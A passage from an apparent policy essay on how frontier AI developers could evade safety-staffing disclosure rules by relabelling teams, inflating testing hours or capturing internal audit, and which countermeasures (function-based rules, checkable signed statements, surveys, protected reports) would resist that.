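| Post of "head of safety evaluation" | Filled | Filled |
| Who can delay a release on safety grounds | The head of safety evaluation, for up to ten working days | Nobody |
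| Who tests whether a model helps to make pathogens | 12 biologists in the team | Nobody |
| Notice due under the title-based rule | | No |
| Notice due under the function-based rule | | Yes, by 11 June |

A stricter title-based rule, like the one for airlines, would also require the company to report the new post-holder's name, but the change would look like an ordinary succession to the regulator. The results are reversed for the honest rename described earlier, which would require a notice under the title-based rule but not under the function-based one.

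The company would next assign the functions to somebody on paper. It could put a product tester's name beside the pathogen tests and have a script run them every quarter, with no biologist to interpret the scores. It could let the new head delay a release only if two product executives agree. Both functions would then have a holder, but officials could ask when the head last used the power to delay a release and who last read the test results. That wouldn't settle every case, because the records wouldn't show whether a power went unused because nobody needed it or because nobody dared to use it.

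### Measured capacity

A rule could also require developers to report figures, such as the staff hours spent on safety tests and the share of computing power those tests use. These figures would reveal the cut in the case of the head of safety who kept her title but lost 36 of her staff.

Reported testing hours depend on what the company counts. Over a 12-week quarter, 40 evaluators working 40 hours a week produce 19,200 hours. If the company cuts the team to 18, the total falls to 8,640. If it then counts a quarter of the time of 100 product engineers as "safety testing", it adds 12,000 hours and can report 20,640, which is 7.5% more than before the cut. A developer could similarly inflate the share of its computing spent on evaluation by counting ordinary performance benchmarks that it would have run anyway. The share can also fall when testing has not been cut. If a developer doubles its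 other computing and keeps its evaluation computing the same, a share of 2% falls to about 1%, though the company still runs every test it ran before.

The overtime study suggests that companies also adjust to sharp numerical limits, so a company might stop one departure short of a one-third limit. That matters less than inflating hours, since one evaluator makes little difference. Hours would be harder to inflate if companies had to report them against named tests and provide the logs on request. Automating a test would also lower the hours, so a fall would only be a reason to ask the company why.

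### A signed statement

A senior officer could sign the list of functions and the figures. People tend to read a document more carefully when they sign it, and the officer would have a reason to ask awkward questions beforehand.

However, the company usually chooses who signs. It could pick an executive who knows little about the evaluations and relies on assurances from managers, who rely on assurances from their own staff, and each of them could honestly believe what they were told.

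The wording of a signed statement matters more than the signatory's rank. "Our safety resources are adequate" is an opinion that would be hard to disprove. A statement such as "From 1 January to 30 June, A. Jones could delay any release for ten working days, and she did so once, in March" can be checked against emails and release records. Companies would probably prefer to sign opinions, so a regulator would have to prescribe wording that can be checked.

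### Internal audit

Internal audit is a standing function that checks whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work, and reports to the board. Schuett (2023) made an early case for it in AI in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, arguing among other things that dangerous capabilities can emerge unnoticed and that developers don't seem to follow best practice in risk governance. In the model he uses, internal audit is the third line of defence, behind the managers who own the risks and the specialists who support and challenge them.

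An auditor who works on site could catch relabelling that a yearly visitor such as the Illinois auditor might miss, but only with the right access. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide the information an auditor might use into four kinds: structural (such as policies and organisation charts), procedural (such as internal reports and the design of controls), operational (such as staff interviews and incident records) and technical (such as logs and code). Relabelling changes the organisation charts first, so an auditor with only structural information would see the new names but not whether the work had changed. Interviews and test logs would show whether the renamed team runs the tests.

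Gomez and colleagues rate audits of governance, which cover matters such as decision rights and escalation, as the cheapest kind and the slowest to go out of date, because governance structures "change infrequently". This is hard to reconcile with their remark that organisational structures at frontier developers evolve rapidly, and with OpenAI's reorganisations in the summer of 2026. They also report that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three would come out between yearly governance audits, so the shorter cycles and ad hoc reviews they discuss would suit this purpose better.

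Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise practices that don't work. Capture may begin routinely, when the board approves a plan of work, proposed by the chief audit executive, that leaves out the power to stop a release. A company could also give the name "internal audit" to a compliance team that reports to the chief executive. Hiring outside specialists to work under an in-house audit head, which Gomez and colleagues call co-sourcing, would make this harder, though management could still influence whom the company hires.

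### Surveys and protected reports

Staff know which tests have stopped. A yearly anonymous survey could ask evaluators whether they can raise concerns and whether anyone acts on them. The EU Code already mentions such surveys as a sign of a healthy risk culture.

Merging teams can hide a fall in the share of evaluators who feel able to object to a release. Suppose 32 of 40 evaluators, or 80%, feel able to object. After the company merges them with 100 product staff, only 16 evaluators do, but so do 95 of the product staff, who seldom have reason to object. The merged group's score is 111 out of 140, or 79%. To show the fall, the survey would have to report results by the work people do, but a group of only four evaluators would be too small to keep their answers anonymous. The unhappiest staff may also have left before the survey.

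One well-informed employee is enough to alert a regulator through a protected report, because it isn't averaged with others. But an evaluator whom the company has moved to product work may fall outside SB 53's definition of who is protected. Employees also need to know that a rule exists and what the company told the regulator. If the filing is confidential, an evaluator can't see that it still lists her as running a test she gave up in March. A rule could require companies to show each person named in a filing the entry about them, which would cost almost nothing.

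### Is a rule that companies can game still worth having?

Supporters of such rules can fairly reply that a company that renames its teams and posts still has to write something down, and someone may later prove it false. In the June example, a developer that filed "Safety Evaluation, 25 staff, responsible for pathogen tests" would have given investigators a dated claim to compare with its test logs. If the developer also made that claim publicly and it was false, the attorney general would have a case under SB 53's ban on false statements. Family Dollar's managerial titles didn't protect it once a court compared them with the work employees did.

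The overtime figures show that the risk of being caught in a false statement doesn't deter much if hardly anybody checks. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that American employers avoid $4 billion a year in overtime by choosing job titles strategically. Federal enforcement of the same law recovered $226 million in back wages in 2019, less than six cents for every dollar avoided. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance because it leaves out private lawsuits, such as the one against Family Dollar. AI developers would be easier to police, since a regulator would have perhaps ten companies to watch instead of hundreds of thousands of employers.

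Krawiec's objection is more serious, because a false label can be harmful as well as useless. If the law rewards a company for having a safety structure, the label protects the company and may reassure people who would otherwise have asked questions. Some AI rules contain such rewards. The EU Code presumes that a certain structure is sufficient, and under California's SB 813 a company can use an audit in its defence in court. A bare duty to notify contains no such reward and should not gain one. A regulator could also state on the form that filing is not evidence that the arrangements are safe.

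Much also depends on how specific the company's disclosures must be. A statement like "Qualified staff oversee testing" is so vague that it can hardly be false, so it provides no evidence of compliance. If the company must give names, powers, dates and the tests each person ran, it can't hide a change by renaming teams or posts without lying about particular facts, and the people it names will know that it lied.
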